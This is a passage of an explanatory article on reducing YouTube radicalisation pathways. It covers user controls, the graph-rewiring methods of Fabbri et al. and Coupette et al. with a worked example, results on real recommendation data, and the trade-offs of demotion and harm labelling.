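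Alt-right videos were an exception to the general pattern. They made up only 6% of the recommendations beside an alt-right video at the start and 5% after 40 more, all from channels the accounts had already watched. This is consistent with YouTube demoting such videos for new viewers, but Liu, Wu and Resnick note that the site may simply have had few alt-right videos left.

The controls help only people who know about them and want fewer of these videos. In the team's survey of American adults, about 44% didn't know that "Not interested" existed, and only about 35% knew about "Don't recommend channel".

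### Replacing a few links

Computer scientists have proposed changing the related-video graph itself. In *Rewiring What-to-Watch-Next Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways*, Francesco Fabbri and four colleagues try to lower their measure of segregation, the largest expected number of hops from any harmful video to a neutral one. For a harmful video u, the expected number is

z(u) = 1 + Σ p(u, v) × z(v)

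The sum covers the harmful videos v that u links to, and p(u, v) is the chance that a walker on u goes to v next.

The method replaces a link between two harmful videos with a link to a neutral one in the same place on the list. The software tries every allowed replacement, makes the one that lowers the largest value most, and starts again. Computer scientists call this a greedy method because each replacement is the best available at that point. A set of 50 chosen this way may not be the best possible 50, but no known method can find the best set in reasonable time on a large graph.

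The researchers also limit how much relevance a list can lose. They multiply each recommended video's relevance score, which is between 0 and 1, by 1 / (1 + log₂(1 + place on the list)) and add up the results. After the replacement, this total must stay above a chosen fraction of the original, such as 90%.

### One replacement, worked through

Suppose there are five videos, and viewers follow the first recommendation 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time.

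| Video | First recommendation | Second recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| News report | Documentary | Interview |
| Documentary | News report | Interview |
| Interview | Rant 1 | News report |
| Rant 1 | Rant 2 | News report |
| Rant 2 | Rant 1 | News report |

Only the rants are harmful. From either one, a walker has an 80% chance of going to the other, so the expected number of hops to a neutral video is z = 1 + 0.8z, which gives z = 5. If we replace the link from Rant 1 to Rant 2 with a link to the interview, both of Rant 1's links lead to neutral videos, and its expected number of hops drops to 1. Rant 2's drops to 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, which is now the largest.

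Linking Rant 1 to the documentary would also give 1.8, so the choice between them depends on the relevance limit. Suppose the relevance scores for someone watching Rant 1 are 0.90 for Rant 2, 0.80 for the news report, 0.78 for the interview and 0.70 for the documentary. First place has a weight of 0.5 and second place 0.387, so the original list scores 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.387 = 0.76. Putting the interview in first place lowers the score to 0.70, which is 92% of the original, and putting the documentary there lowers it to 0.66, or 87%. A 90% limit therefore allows the interview but not the documentary.

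But the interview's own first recommendation is Rant 1, so most walkers will go straight back. Coupette, Neumann and Gionis (2023), in *Reducing Exposure to Harmful Content via Graph Rewiring*, criticise the earlier method for ignoring this. They give each video i a harm score c(i) from 0 to 1 and assume that a viewer has a fixed chance of stopping after each video. The expected harm from starting at video i is

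e(i) = c(i) + Σ p(i, j) × e(j)

where the sum covers all the videos that i links to, and the chances p(i, j) add up to less than 1 because some viewers stop. Their method minimises the total of e(i) over all starting videos.

If viewers in the example have a 10% chance of stopping after each video, they watch ten videos on average. The table compares possible replacements without accounting for the relevance limit.

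| Replacement | Longest expected run of harmful videos | Harmful videos in an average session of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Rant 1 links to the interview instead of Rant 2 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Rant 1 links to the documentary instead of Rant 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| The interview links to the documentary instead of Rant 1 | 5.0 | 1.4 |

Changing the interview's link gives the lowest exposure because it removes the only route from neutral videos to harmful ones, even though the rants still lead to each other as often as before. Fabbri and colleagues' method would never make this change, because it edits only the links of harmful videos. It reduces how long viewers stay among those videos but doesn't change how they reach them.

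### Results on real links

Fabbri and colleagues tested their method on graphs they built from the video recommendations that Ribeiro and colleagues had collected in 2019. With five recommendations per video and a 90% relevance limit, replacing ten recommendations shortened the longest average random walk out of the extreme videos by over 40%. With ten recommendations per video, replacing 50 shortened it by nearly 80%. But that walk was about 720 hops to begin with, so a random walker starting at the worst video would still have needed roughly 150 hops to leave.

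Coupette and colleagues used data from the same line of research. In graphs with several hundred thousand links, replacing 100 links halved the total exposure to harmful videos, while every recommendation list kept at least 95% of its relevance. So few replacements were enough because a small number of heavily linked videos received much of the traffic, and some of them linked directly to harmful videos.

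The method worked much less well on news articles. The links between articles were based on text similarity and connected reliable and unreliable articles much more often than the YouTube links connected neutral and harmful videos. No small set of links carried most of the traffic, so there were no obvious ones to replace. Content-based similarity may be harder to correct this way for the same reason that it separates propaganda from rebuttals poorly.

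These results come from simulated walkers on fixed graphs, whereas YouTube generates recommendations separately for each viewer. PLUM has no list of related videos to edit, though a platform could apply the same idea when it ranks candidates. Real viewers may also ignore the replacement, especially if they prefer extreme videos.

### What the remedies cost

Demotion can hide harmless videos. Suppose 1% of a million videos are borderline. Software that catches 86% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would demote 8,600 borderline videos and 9,900 harmless ones. A campaign against extremism that uses the same words as the extremists would be at particular risk of being wrongly demoted. YouTube hasn't published its error rates. It promises on its policy page to notify creators and hear appeals when it removes a video, but not when it demotes one.

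Rewiring depends even more clearly on how videos are labelled. Fabbri and colleagues counted the intellectual dark web as harmful along with the alt-lite and the alt-right, so 43% to 48% of the videos in their graphs were labelled harmful. When Coupette and colleagues ran the earlier method on their own data, it worked with one set of labels but made no progress once they also labelled anti-feminist videos as harmful. Their own method was more stable, but they warn that someone could choose harm scores that target minorities or political opponents. "Not interested" avoids this problem because each viewer decides what to remove, though viewers could also use it to remove every opinion they disagree with.

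The loss of relevance may be small. YouTube says watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted sensational tabloid videos in 2015. This is some evidence against Tufekci's explanation that stronger material keeps people watching, although tabloid gossip is not political extremism. In the rewiring studies, relevance is only a score that software calculates, and nobody has tested whether viewers would be satisfied with the new lists. Strictly limiting the loss of relevance also makes rewiring less effective. When Coupette and colleagues required lists to keep 99% of their relevance, the software often replaced one harmful video with another that was just as harmful or worse, because the replacement led to less harm later.

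YouTube's demotion of extreme videos would make little difference to people who seek them out, because they can search, subscribe, or follow links from other sites. Subscribers to extremist channels accounted for most extremist viewing in 2020. The demotion mainly affects people who have not yet subscribed, so it is better suited to preventing first encounters than to changing established habits. It may be one reason researchers found so little exposure among non-subscribers that year, but nobody outside YouTube can check this without comparable browsing data from when the demotion is switched off.
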